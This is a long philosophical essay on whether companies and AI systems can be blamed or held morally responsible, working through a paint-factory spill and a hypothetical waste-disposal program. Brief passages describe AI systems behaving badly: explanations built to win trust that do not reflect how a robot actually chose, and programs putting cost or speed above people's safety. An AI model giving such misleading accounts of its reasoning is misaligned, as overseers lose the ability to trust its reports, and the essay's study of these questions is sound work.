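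Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, objects to earlier work by Johnson and Thomas Powers, which called artefacts agents. The people who had a speed bump built intend cars to slow down, but the speed bump itself doesn't. Brey agrees, though, that artefacts aren't morally neutral, and he proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or somebody's moral behaviour. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump and a traffic controller are both intentional moral factors, while a pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental one. A factor can also be negative, like oil on the road.

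The old checklist and the habit of reading notices every ten days were accidental negative factors at the factory. Brey's method would help an investigator find such factors and decide what to change. He also thinks it can help with assigning responsibility, because it shows what each person contributed. But where artefacts are involved, he assigns responsibility only to human beings. In the factory case, his analysis would give a full list of what went wrong but leave nobody to blame. He excludes artefacts because they can't deliberate about right and wrong and because people can't reason with them. These reasons don't obviously apply to a company that can consider a letter and change its rules.

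### The least that a target needs

According to Fleming, any theory of state responsibility has to explain which acts are the state's own, what makes it the same state over time, and who should bear the costs. Similar requirements apply to anything else people might hold responsible.

People must first be able to identify the target, including where it ends and which acts belong to it. This is rarely a problem with a human being. With a company, rules about authority largely determine both, but Hanson's extended agencies lack such rules.

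The target must also persist from the time of the act until it is held responsible. On Fleming's account, which he takes from Hobbes, a crowd becomes a single person when its members authorise a common representative. It stays the same person as long as there is an unbroken succession of representatives, even if its territory and population change completely. Fleming argues that Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist for years while other countries occupied all their land and hardly anyone recognised them, because representatives went on speaking and acting in their names.

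Finally, something has to be able to bear the burden, whether by paying, explaining or changing its ways. A state or company can do this only through individuals, and part of the burden will fall on people who did nothing wrong. Sometimes this hardly matters, as when a large state pays a debt of a million dollars without any citizen noticing. Fleming thinks that when the burden is heavy and old, earlier generations can authorise a government on behalf of later ones, much as parents can appoint a lawyer for a child. He calls this authorisation by fiction. It is weaker than real authorisation, so later generations may reject an obligation if nobody took proper account of their interests.

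People blame the dead, who can bear nothing, but this is only an apparent exception. Blaming a dead man means judging what he did, and nobody can demand anything of him now. Identifying him is enough for that judgement, while continuity and the ability to bear a burden matter when someone wants an answer.

A target can meet these requirements without being an entity in its own right, in the sense of existing apart from people's rules and roles. Hobbes's bridge could meet them all if it had an overseer and a repair fund. Since even a bridge could meet them, the requirements aren't enough to make something blameworthy. If the bridge fell down, the fund might owe compensation, but the anger should be directed at whoever had neglected the repairs. Blameworthiness also requires Radtke's other conditions, such as being open to reasons.

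### A company refounded under a new name

Suppose the paint company's owners wind it up a month after the spill. They have already registered another company, which buys the factory cheaply, hires the same people for the same jobs and uses the same checklists. The old company's remaining money goes to its shareholders. When a villager writes to ask about the wells, she gets a reply saying that the old company no longer exists.

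On the aggregate theory, the new name changes nothing, because the people are the same. But none of them was at fault for the spill, so the theory gives the villager no target she didn't already have. If the staff and shareholders had all been replaced over twenty years while the company kept its name, the theory would also seem to imply, strangely, that the company was now a different aggregate.

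On a strict fiction theory, the reply is correct, because the law ended one legal person and created another. Hobbes wrote that dissolution is a capital punishment for corporate bodies, but here the owners dissolved their own company and resumed business the next morning. Courts can refuse to accept this result. American courts, for example, can hold a buyer liable for the seller's debts when the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. But a court that does so is treating something other than the registered entity as having continued.

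The answer is less certain on Fleming's account of succession. The old company's representatives stopped speaking for it when they wound it up, so the chain of succession seems to have broken. But the same directors now run the same business with the same owners' approval, and one could say that only the name of the role has changed. Fleming developed the account for states, which usually can't set up a legal replacement for themselves as quickly as a company can.

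The course-of-action view fits the case better. The new company has kept everything that made the spill more than bad luck: the aim of keeping disposal cheap, the division of labour and the instruction to open the valve when the tank is full. It can also answer for itself, since its directors can read the letter, change the checklist and pay for the wells. If they refuse because the company has a new name, the villagers can reasonably treat this as a refusal by the company that poisoned them. The owners also did wrong individually by deliberately putting the money out of reach, whether or not anyone was at fault before.

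If a competitor buys the empty factory, throws away the checklists and brings in its own staff, it may have to clean up the tank, but it didn't poison anybody. If the old company remains on the register with no staff and no money, the villagers can still sue it as a legal person, but it can't pay or change how it behaves. A company can therefore continue to exist in law after its organisation has gone, and the organisation seems to matter more for blame.

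This qualifies Radtke's claim about ontology. The villagers don't need to know what kind of thing a company is, but they do need some idea of what makes it the same company later, and the register can't always provide one. Sometimes that idea won't pick out a single company. If the owners had divided the business between two new companies, each with half the staff and a copy of every checklist, both would have a fair claim to be the old one. A court could split the bill for the wells between them, but it is less clear what it would mean for each to bear half the blame. The problem is worse for computer programs, which anyone can copy in full.

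## What blame can do when its target has no feelings

Even if the villagers can identify the paint company, reason with it and send it a bill, being angry with it may be as pointless as being angry with a wall. Shoemaker was living in New Orleans at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill. He recalls that everyone there was angry with BP, but that the anger soon faded because people could find nothing to aim it at. He thinks the experience reveals a paradox. Three claims all look plausible, but they can't all be true:

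1. A company can be blameworthy, since it can weigh reasons, make decisions and decide wrongly.
2. Nobody can sensibly direct angry blame at a company as distinct from its members.
3. Anything that is blameworthy is open to blame.

The case for the second claim comes from the philosopher Michael McKenna, who compares holding people responsible to a conversation. Actions have meaning for others, much as remarks do. Anger is a response to that meaning, and the wrongdoer may then explain, apologise or feel guilty. To take part, a wrongdoer has to understand how others will interpret what she did, which McKenna thinks requires emotions. On his view, only someone who can feel resentment can properly be resented. He is extremely sceptical that actual companies can take part, but he can still accept that a company violates moral standards and should pay for the damage.

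Shoemaker resolves the paradox by dividing responsibility into kinds. Because a company is answerable but not accountable, it is open to disapproval and protest but not to angry blame, which demands that the wrongdoer feel what its victims went through. He also allows that a company can have something that functions as regret, which he takes to consist in judging that a decision was poor and changing how one decides.

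This solution removes the contradiction, but it implies that most of what the villagers feel toward the company is misplaced. Attributionists can't use it because they reject the division into kinds.

### Deserving blame

Someone who thinks that companies have no minds may object to blaming them in any way. The desert objection runs as follows:

1. Something deserves blame only if it can grasp the blame or suffer from it.
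2. A system without a mind can do neither.
3. So a system without a mind never deserves blame.
4. It is confused to blame something that can't deserve it.
5. So it is confused to blame a system without a mind.

The part about suffering is most plausible for punishment. Robert Sparrow, who wrote about autonomous weapons, held that nothing counts as punishment unless its target can suffer. But people blame the dead, who can't suffer from blame or grasp it. A defender of the opening premise could say that the target must have been able to grasp blame when it acted, which would still exclude companies but not the dead. The premise is then nearly the same as the agency requirement, so it needs independent support, such as McKenna's comparison with conversation.

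One can challenge either of the objection's first two premises by arguing that a company has something equivalent to understanding blame, or that blame can be justified by something other than what its target understands or suffers.

### States that do the work of guilt

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess take the first course in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017). By Shoemaker's account, they break guilt down into its parts. A guilty person believes she has done wrong, keeps her attention on it, wants to change her ways and thinks these reactions are apt. They treat indignation similarly, as a belief that someone else has done wrong together with a readiness to punish, which subsides when the wrongdoer shows guilt. A company can do all of this. The paint company's board might record that the company was at fault, put the spill on the agenda of every meeting and replace the checklists. Their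 argument has two premises:

1. The painful feeling of guilt matters to responsibility only because it helps people notice what they did wrong and moves them to put it right.
2. A company can notice its wrongs and put them right without the feeling.

They conclude that companies can have moral equivalents of guilt and indignation, whether or not these are strictly emotions.

Shoemaker rejects the opening premise with an argument from forgiveness. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house and didn't turn up. She may forgive you if you apologise or make it up to her, but psychologists have found that the best predictor of forgiveness is sincere remorse. If she learned that your apology was a trick, she would probably take back her forgiveness. Remorse, as Shoemaker understands it, means seeing what you did through the other person's eyes and being pained by it. He thinks nothing else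 can replace it, because it isn't a tool for producing better behaviour.

The psychological evidence is about people forgiving other people, so we can't infer from it what the villagers would want from a company. They might be satisfied with less than they would want from a person.

Björnsson pressed this point with a hypothetical case in which BP writes to everyone it harmed, shows that it understands their outrage, brings in independent experts, and holds regular meetings about what it should have done differently. A recipient who concluded that none of this was a ploy might well stop being angry. Shoemaker answers that these are only decisions and actions. If the recipient later wondered whether BP was sincere, she would have nothing to find out, because a company has no feelings that its letters could express or disguise.

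This seems too strong. She might find minutes in which the directors agreed to drop the meetings once the newspapers lost interest, or she might find that they kept the meetings going through a year of heavy losses. Either discovery would be evidence about whether BP meant what it wrote, even though neither concerns a feeling.

Shoemaker partly concedes this, suggesting that sincerity may be what matters and that remorse is only how humans signal it. He borrows an idea from the economist Robert Frank, who thinks emotions are useful partly because they commit people to behaviour that goes against their short-term interests. A company could install a similar commitment device, a costly response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong. The paint company might, for example, adopt a rule that any spill closes the plant until an outside inspector has heard from everyone affected. Shoemaker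 thinks such a device could make a company accountable to some extent, though companies would have to do far more than they do now. He therefore disagrees with Björnsson and Hess less about whether a company could have an equivalent of remorse than about whether present companies have one.

### Blame for its effects and for the sake of those who blame

Salviato's pragmatic case for treating companies as if they were blameworthy works only if doing so has useful effects and useful effects can justify blaming something that doesn't deserve it.

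Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that writers on business ethics and corporate crime too often reduce corporate moral agency to "obvious instrumentalism". One reason to agree is that the effects of blame don't depend on who did wrong. If the government fined a careful competitor of the paint company and publicized the fine, every paint factory might review its checklists. Salviato would presumably say that this is unfair, or that the practice works only as long as people trust it to pick out real wrongdoing. But then there must be some standard for when a company has done wrong, which the usefulness of blame doesn't supply.

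Child replies that blaming powerful entities upholds the dignity of those who blame, however the company reacts. This seems to assume that people keep their dignity by refusing to accept treatment that ranks them too low, and that a company can treat people this way whether or not it feels anything. The paint company had far more power over the village than the village had over it. By blaming the company, the villagers refuse to accept that their water was never worth the effort of reading a notice on time, which they would be accepting if they regarded the poisoning as they would a landslide.

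Several philosophers hold that blame is at its core a form of protest. In their standard example, a slave in seventeenth-century America blames his owner, who is merely amused. The blame is still apt, they argue, because the slave is standing up for himself. Shoemaker objects that protest and blame can each occur without the other. Sister Helen Prejean, holding a candlelight vigil outside a prison before an execution, protests without blaming anyone. People also blame without protesting when a loved one has made a mess of something but never doubted their worth. And the slave's blame would have achieved something more if his anger had made the owner see with horror what he had done.

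These examples count against the view that all blame is protest, but Child needs only the weaker claim that some blame is. Still, the villagers could stand up for themselves just as bravely by blaming the wrong company. Their dignity gives them a reason to blame whoever wronged them, but they need other grounds for thinking that the paint company did.

### Who pays the fine

Hasnas argues that even if companies are fit to bear moral responsibility, as Pettit thinks, people shouldn't ascribe it to them. He made the case in *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* (2017), and Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, restates it. His target is Pettit's worry about people who incorporate to escape blame. The argument can be set out in five steps:

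1. Companies already face damages, administrative penalties and loss of reputation.
2. These are more than enough to deter people from incorporating to escape responsibility.
3. The only thing that moral responsibility could add to these incentives is criminal punishment, which for a company means a fine, usually about a tenth the size of the damages.
4. The fine falls on customers, employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.
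5. It is unjust to punish the innocent.

BP fits the third step fairly well. Its fines were roughly a tenth of what it paid in all.

An invented example illustrates the fourth step. A court fines the paint company $12 million. The company sells 4 million tins a year, employs 1,000 people and has 10 million shares. It raises its prices a little, cancels a bonus and cuts the dividend to cover the rest.

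| Who pays | How | Loss to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Higher price | $0.50 a tin | $2 million |
| Employees | No bonus | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Shareholders | Lower dividend | $0.70 a share | $7 million |

The night technician loses $3,000 for following a checklist. A pensioner who bought a thousand shares the week after the spill loses $700. An investor who sold out the week before keeps years of dividends partly funded by cheap waste disposal. Villagers who buy the company's paint contribute 50 cents a tin. The money goes to the treasury, so none of it pays for new wells.

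But if the court had awarded the village $12 million in damages, the company could have raised the money in the same way, and Hasnas doesn't object to damages. He can say that damages repay a debt and that repaying a debt isn't a punishment. The injustice of the fine must then be that innocent people lose money as a punishment. A defender of fines will answer that the court punished the company and that the shareholders merely suffered some of the effects, as a prisoner's children do when he goes to jail. The comparison helps only if there is a company to punish in addition to its people. Hasnas would point out that the prisoner serves his own sentence, whereas human beings pay every dollar of the company's fine.

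Amy Sepinwall questions whether all these people are innocent in the relevant sense. If one member of a relay team takes drugs, all four lose their medals, including those who knew nothing about it. She argues that executives belong to a team in the same way, and that those who take credit for the company's successes must accept blame for its wrongs. American law already allows something similar for some offences. Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a drug company, was convicted over misbranded drugs he had neither shipped nor known about. Hasnas replies that punishing blameless executives more widely would give unscrupulous ones an advantage over conscientious ones and so lead to more crime. Sepinwall limits her argument to people who deserve credit when the company does well, so it would hardly apply to the night technician.

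Pouncy (2011), in *Reevaluating Corporate Criminal Responsibility*, challenges Hasnas's side by treating corporate criminal liability as a question of power. Criminal law expresses what a society expects, and most people don't expect it to exempt corporations from punishment. If it is worth saying publicly that a company did wrong, damages may not be enough, because the company can settle without admitting anything. Hasnas still opposes corporate criminal liability, most recently in *The Forlorn Hope* (2022). But a court could address much of Pouncy's concern by convicting the company and fining it a dollar.

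One of the safeguards Hasnas lists is loss of reputation, which depends on a kind of blame. A company's reputation suffers because the public ascribes its employees' wrongs to it, which he calls "metaphorical" responsibility. If people came to believe that a company can't really do wrong, those wrongs would presumably damage its reputation less. So Hasnas has a serious case against corporate fines, but it relies on the public continuing to blame companies.

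### Whether there is any point in blaming a machine

A fine on a company at least ends up with people who can feel it, and the company can learn from it through them. A program has no members. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, nevertheless argue that it can make sense to blame one. They have in mind AI systems that are minimal agents, and they separate the question whether blaming such a system makes sense from the question whether it is blameworthy. Their argument has three premises:

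1. The practice of blaming has several valuable functions.
2. If it would still serve enough of them when aimed at a new kind of target, people have some reason to extend it to that target, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
3. It would still serve enough of them when aimed at AI systems.

They support the third premise by considering the functions of blame one at a time. They reject retribution because they don't believe there is anything good in making the guilty suffer, and they can't see how blame would hurt an AI system that has no painful experiences and no wish to avoid blame.

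Blame can also change behaviour. A system could learn from complaints directly, or pass them to a human supervisor who adjusts its priorities. Altehenger and Menges think machines might one day be better than people at changing in response to blame, because people often fail to do what they know they should, or respond by blaming someone else.

Blame can also start a conversation about what went wrong. In 2024 they doubted that any existing system could take part in one, because none could explain or justify how it reached its decisions. But people also discuss the crimes of slaveholders and Nazis who are long dead, and doing so helps them think about how to act. People could discuss a self-driving car in the same way if it put a quick journey ahead of the safety of pedestrians.

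Protest and signalling work similarly. Pedestrians can protest against the car's priorities even if the car never registers the protest. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who objected out loud would show the other customers that she opposed the practice and that they had her support.

Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges take this idea from Scanlon, who holds that blaming someone means revising one's relationship with them because of what their conduct shows. Suppose a household relies on a program that draws up the staff rota and also looks for bargains online. Its owners trained it to put the rota first, but it starts putting bargains first, and the staff quarrel over the resulting confusion. The owners stop relying on it. Altehenger and Menges compare this with suspending a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident, or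 giving less to a charity that has misused donations.

Some of these functions apply to a bridge as well as to an AI system. If a bridge collapses under a bus, I can show that I care about the passengers by cursing the bridge, and I will stop driving over it. Protest separates the two better, because the car puts speed before safety, while the bridge has no priorities to protest against. But people can protest against a bad law without thinking that the law deserves anything, and they could protest against the car's priorities in the same way.

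Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether an AI system could be. Even if an AI system couldn't be blameworthy, they argue, blaming it might still be all right, because the usual objection to undeserved blame is that it unfairly harms someone, and blame doesn't harm a machine. They allow that the reason to blame a machine may be outweighed if blaming it lets a guilty designer escape.

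This answers only part of the desert objection, because blame can be mistaken as well as unfair. If I am angry with the car for its contempt for pedestrians, I harm nobody, but I am wrong, because the car has neither contempt nor respect for them. The argument therefore works best for forms of blame that don't involve a claim about the target's feelings.

### Whether holding something responsible can make it so

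Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, tries to show that current theories of responsibility already leave some room for machines. He contrasts two views of responsibility. The first treats it as a property that a person has or lacks, which people try to detect. The second, which goes back to Strawson, treats it as a process in which people hold one another responsible, and being responsible depends on those practices. Tigard doesn't adopt either view outright, but he relies heavily on the second.

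If the practices come first, people can extend some of them to machines. As Altehenger and Menges report, Tigard suggests designing systems that can tell their users why they behaved as they did, and thinks machines might learn from being blamed. People could also sanction machines, though he expects this to work less well on machines with greater general intelligence than humans. He doesn't think people can hold machines responsible in all the ways they hold each other responsible. He admits that an account based on consequences will dissatisfy some philosophers, since it may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else.

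Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, objects that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom the authorities arrest as a spy. They ask him where a secret briefcase is, and he says truthfully that he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and a billion people blame him. His argument is roughly this:

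1. The tourist lacks the mental states that would make him blameworthy.
2. No amount of blame from other people can give him those states.
3. A robot lacks them too, even if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's.
4. So blaming a robot can't make it blameworthy.

The example shows that a whole society can be wrong about who is to blame, but not that the mistake must be about facts of a mind. The tourist is innocent first of all because he didn't spy. Someone who thinks of responsibility as a process can agree, since the practice of blaming has rules about evidence and excuses. The third premise depends on the assumption that blameworthiness requires mental states a robot doesn't have, which defenders of non-agential responsibility deny.

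Champagne's other main example is awkward for his argument. Health officials in Quebec could find no nursing degree for a woman who had worked as a nurse for twenty years. They found no sign of incompetence, but everyone agreed that she wasn't a real nurse. Champagne takes this to show that people care about what things are, not only how well they perform. But someone is a real nurse largely because a recognised body has trained and licensed her. If responsibility worked the same way, a community could confer it.

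His point about explanations is stronger. A robot may choose its actions with one set of components and explain them with another, and engineers have found that the components that best win people's trust need not be the ones that perform the task best. The explanation may then be a story that people like to hear. Giving such an explanation, however sensible it sounds, doesn't count as answering for the action.

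In his reply, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard agrees that machines are too unlike people to bear the same sorts of responsibility. But he maintains that human attitudes and practices have priority and can adapt to new members of the community. He also objects that Champagne seems to make guilt depend on the verdict when he writes that once a jury finds someone guilty, that person "is (and thus was) guilty". This objection is weak, since Champagne had stipulated a proper method of inquiry. Tigard has a stronger objection to Champagne's claim that people have thought of responsibility as a property for too long to change. Strawson's influence suggests that philosophers, at least, can change how they think about it.

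Tigard mentions a 2016 report of a mother who said that a security robot at a shopping centre in Stanford had injured her small son. Suppose people started scolding such robots, demanding explanations from them and taking them out of service as a penalty. Tigard could say that these people were holding the robots responsible in a limited way, while Champagne would say that they were pretending. The two can agree about everything the robots do and everything people do to them, and the reasons for and against these practices would be the same either way. On either view, the mother can't get the robot to appreciate what it did to her son.

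### What remains without a mind

Holding someone responsible usually involves several things at once, and they depend on different facts about the target.

Judging conduct is the part of blame that requires the least from its target. The villagers can judge that the company's arrangements put cheap disposal before their safety, and that judgment is true or false whether or not the company feels anything. The same goes for a waste-disposal program that opens a valve because it ranks cost above everything else.

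Demanding reasons makes sense if the answer can be connected with what the target does. A company without a mind can meet this condition because its employees understand the question and its procedures can make it act on their answer. A program that merely produces plausible explanations doesn't meet it. A program would come much closer if its explanations accurately described why it acted and it changed its behavior when someone showed that its reasons were bad.

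Blame can still correct a target that has no feelings, but this shows little about whether the target is responsible, since people also correct thermostats. Correction is part of holding something responsible only when it works by giving the target reasons. Villagers who persuade the company to rewrite the checklist are treating the company as answerable, whereas a technician who resets the waste program's priorities is just repairing it.

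Sanctions can still work as incentives if the target adjusts its plans to avoid losses, but they can't work as retribution because the target itself can't suffer. Sanctioning a company raises a further problem, since it can make people suffer, often people who weren't at fault.

Resentment loses the most when its target has no feelings. Part of it is a refusal to accept being treated as if one didn't matter, and the villagers can direct that at a company that never felt anything about them. The other part is the wish that whoever did it should understand what it was like, which the company can't do. A manager at the factory may come to understand, and may be sorry, but that doesn't satisfy the wish because she isn't the one who poisoned the wells.

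## Whether having one's aims set by a designer excuses

Even a waste program that gave its real reasons for opening the valve, and changed its behaviour when those reasons turned out to be bad, might have an excuse. It put low cost first because engineers had set that priority before it made any decisions. When someone sets a person's priorities in this way, we usually blame whoever set them.

### Beth and the dean

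Much of the debate about this excuse starts from a case invented by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, like Ann, approves of her life when she reflects on it. Although their present psychology is alike in every way that matters, Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous, because of how each came by her values.

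Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), apply this idea to robots. Critics of robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting the robot every capacity anyone has asked for. It has emotions, reflects on its values and foresees the consequences of what it does. They still doubt that it is responsible, because other people gave it its character. Their argument is roughly this:

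1. An agent isn't responsible for what it does if it acts on values that someone covertly implanted in it.
2. Engineers who fix a system's aims and ways of choosing do something relevantly like covertly implanting values.
3. So a designed system isn't responsible for what it does.

The comparison between design and implanting needs defence, because the dean destroyed values that Beth already had, and a new robot has none to destroy. Hakli and Mäkelä rely on another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates someone with certain desires already in place. Mele calls such desires compelled, because the person didn't arrange to have them and can't get rid of them. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot's basic aims are compelled in the same way, even if the robot learns. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a measure of success, which engineers supply with a reward function, a formula that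 scores what the robot does. The robot may find surprising ways to get a high score, but learning can't change its basic aim of getting one.

One objection is that human beings don't choose the genes and parents that shape them. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, answer that outside influence doesn't matter in itself, so long as a person's choices come from goals and values that are authentically hers. In the earlier paper they imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, has a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way.

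But the son must have judged his father's values by some standard. Perhaps he found that he couldn't bear his victims' suffering. He didn't choose to mind suffering, and he probably couldn't stop if he tried. If a desire like that undermines responsibility for whatever results from it, he deserves no more credit for his conversion than blame for the killing. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that he had many such desires and could use some of them to overturn others. This distinguishes him from a robot with a single reward function, but the difference is in how rich and flexible their values are, and engineers could in principle design a robot with many conflicting desires.

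### Why a company might escape

Courtenage develops a version of the argument that covers companies as well as machines, and his objection is only about control. Much like List, he grants that a machine can do whatever a company does to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. He also does not think a lack of consciousness settles the matter, since people hold companies responsible without supposing that companies are conscious.

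He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from interfering with how he chooses. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to suffer. He keeps an eye on the neighbour's business partner, ready to stop the partner from doing anything that would spare the neighbour. The partner steals the neighbour's savings without any prompting. He couldn't have spared the neighbour, but he is still responsible, because he did what he wanted to do. If the man had instead altered the partner's mind so that harming the neighbour was all he could think of doing, the partner would not be responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane has a name, "covert nonconstraining control", for cases in which someone does exactly what he wants but others have secretly arranged what he wants. Courtenage argues that design has the same effect:

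1. People make an artificial entity to achieve some goal of theirs, and they need assurance that it will do so.
2. A design provides this assurance only if it settles what the entity wants and how it chooses, as well as what it can do.
3. An agent lacks the control that responsibility requires if others have settled its wants and ways of choosing like this.
4. So an artificial entity has an excuse for whatever it does, unless something offsets its design.
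5. A company has human members whose wills lie outside its design, and its own will depends partly on theirs.
6. A machine has no such members.
7. So a company can be responsible, but a machine can't.

The founders of a software company write its first policies with profit in mind. Years later, its directors may come to care about pollution for reasons unrelated to the founders' plans, and write that concern into the policies. A machine's users can also get its aims changed. But Courtenage thinks users are only associated with the machine, whereas directors are part of the company itself.

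He also considers how a machine might escape without members. Building a random element into its decisions wouldn't help. Someone who rolls a die to decide whether to hurt people is responsible because she chose to obey the die, but a machine's designers made that choice for it. A machine that rewrote its own code would still use the standards in the old code to decide what to change. Courtenage is more worried by very weak designs. He imagines a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how from happy people. He concedes that such a robot might have enough freedom to be responsible, but doesn't say how weak the design would have to be.

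### A charter that nobody can change

Suppose the founder of the paint company distrusted his successors and wrote a charter that requires the cheapest lawful method of waste disposal, voids any decision to use another method, and cannot be amended. The staff have as much free will as anyone else, and they can complain about the rule or resign. But whatever they come to value, the company will keep putting cheap disposal first.

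Courtenage's account implies two different answers about this company. He says that consisting of free people restores a company's responsibility, and that their power to revise its policies is only an effect of this. On that view, the chartered company is responsible. But he also says that free members matter because the company's values depend on theirs. The chartered company's relevant values don't, so it has the same excuse as a machine. I think the second answer is better, because members who can't affect what a company wants make it no freer than users make a machine.

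Courtenage could reply that manipulation excuses only when it is total, and that the staff still decide a great deal. But partial manipulation seems to excuse people for what it makes them do. If brainwashers gave an otherwise normal woman an irresistible wish to poison her neighbour, she would have an excuse for the poisoning, though not for cheating on her taxes. Likewise, if the spill followed from the one clause that nobody can change, the company would have an excuse for the spill, even if it freely chose its range of colours.

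Machines raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a committee of villagers and engineers meets every month to review the waste program's priorities, and the program always adopts its decisions. Courtenage would say that the committee is merely associated with the program. But we could equally describe the committee and the program together as a small organisation that uses a lot of software. On either description, people who understand what is at stake can change the aims. It would be odd if responsibility depended on which description we preferred.

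Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold a group such as a company responsible in its own right. In their view, people create a group to serve a purpose of their own, and this purpose becomes the core of the group's values. The group's judgements can differ from its members' judgements, as in Pettit's voting example, but only because the members wanted a procedure that allows this. The members also control everything they do on the group's behalf. Courtenage draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that companies depend on free human beings.

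Courtenage therefore has to explain how a company can get its freedom from its members without leaving all the responsibility with them. If the directors review the disposal policy and decide to keep it, they are obvious people to blame. The company's own responsibility matters most when every member was careful, as at the paint factory, where nobody used their freedom to reconsider the checklist.

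### Whose goals an AI system pursues

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also concludes that AI systems can't be morally responsible, but she doesn't compare them to victims of manipulation. She accepts that advanced systems are minimal agents. Her main example is an app that monitors people's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when it is unsure, it may overestimate the risk that a user will harm himself. This makes sense if the overall goal is to encourage people to seek help, but that goal came from the designers. The app can only set sub-goals that serve it. An animal is different, because its goals of surviving and reproducing don't come from somebody else's research programme. Her argument can be put in three steps:

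1. Only an agent that sets goals of its own can be morally responsible.
2. Apart from sub-goals, an AI system's goals come from the people who design it.
3. So an AI system can't be morally responsible.

Popa thinks that responsibility gaps appear only when people ignore human goals. In her example, a toy robot learns to race around an apartment and injures a child. Its makers meant it to entertain the child, and everyone expects toys to be safe, so we can ask the makers why its design allowed it to run into people. Nobody seems responsible if we ignore those goals and look only at what the robot learned.

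The opening step is doubtful. A contract killer takes his goal from a client, who picks the victim and leaves him to choose only the time and place, yet he is a murderer. Popa could reply that the killer has a further goal of his own, earning the fee. That reply doesn't cover a soldier who wants only to obey orders and who carries out a massacre because his commander wants one. He is to blame because he could have considered the order and refused. So taking a goal from someone else doesn't excuse an agent that can reconsider it. To show that the app isn't responsible, Popa would have to show that it can't reconsider the goal its designers gave it, and this brings back the question of control.

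### Ernie's zygote

Beth had a life and values of her own before the dean interfered, so she is a poor model for a new robot. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) turns to what philosophers of free will call design cases, in which the interference comes at the start of the agent's life. One of these, also by Mele, is set in a deterministic universe, where the state of the universe at any time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later.

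A being called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows enough about the universe to work out exactly what each possible zygote would grow up to do. She assembles one, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, and then leaves it alone. The zygote becomes Ernie, an unusually rational and self-controlled man. Thirty years later he weighs his reasons, decides what it would be best to do, and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted. To make this a question about blame, let us say he swindles his aunt out of her house.

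Another man could start from an identical zygote, formed in the ordinary way, and live an identical life. He would swindle his aunt after exactly the same deliberation, and given the past and the laws of nature, his act would be just as inevitable. Anyone who excuses Ernie but blames this man has to explain why Diana's plan, which Ernie never knew about, makes a difference.

Incompatibilists avoid the problem by excusing both men, since they think nobody is responsible for anything in a deterministic universe. Derk Pereboom argues for this with four cases in which a man called Plum kills a man called White. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate the adult Plum's brain. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trains him to be selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no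 difference between one case and the next that could matter to responsibility, so he concludes that if the manipulated Plum isn't responsible, the ordinary one isn't either.

Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, disagree about manipulation. Some take a "hard line", holding that manipulated agents are responsible as long as they have the right psychology. Harry Frankfurt wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Others take a "soft line". In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes soft-liners as holding that the agent is responsible in some manipulation cases but not in others, where some further condition isn't met. John Martin Fischer takes a soft line on people like Beth, whose way of reasoning is no longer her own, but a hard line on people like Ernie, who never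 had any other.

| | Someone altered as an adult | Someone designed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Watson | Responsible | Responsible |
| Fischer | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Gudmunsen | Not responsible | Not responsible for acts whose main source is the designer |
| Pereboom | Not responsible | Not responsible, and nor is anyone else if determinism is true |

Mele says that compatibilists should see no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and a normal one. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, whose account of autonomy comes from Mele. They could point out that Ernie can reconsider his values, while the devil's creature cannot give up some of its values. But then their argument would excuse only robots with fixed aims, whoever or whatever had fixed them.

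Gudmunsen has since argued that designed agents can be responsible on all mainstream theories of responsibility, though on some theories they would be much harder to design. On Frankfurt's view, engineers need only give a system the right psychology, whereas incompatibilists would presumably also require its choices to be undetermined in the right way.

Gudmunsen's own view in the thesis is a stricter soft line, on which an agent isn't autonomous over an action if another agent is the action's "causal source", roughly the cause it most reliably depends on. I am normally the source of my going home, because I would go home in all sorts of circumstances if I had decided to, and wouldn't if I hadn't. Diana is the source of Ernie's swindle, but ordinary parents aren't the source of what their children do, because deciding to have a child settles very little about how the child will act. In 2023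 Gudmunsen thought that designers were the source of most of what existing machine-learning systems do, so those systems couldn't be responsible. He thought artificial organisms that evolve were more promising candidates for responsibility.

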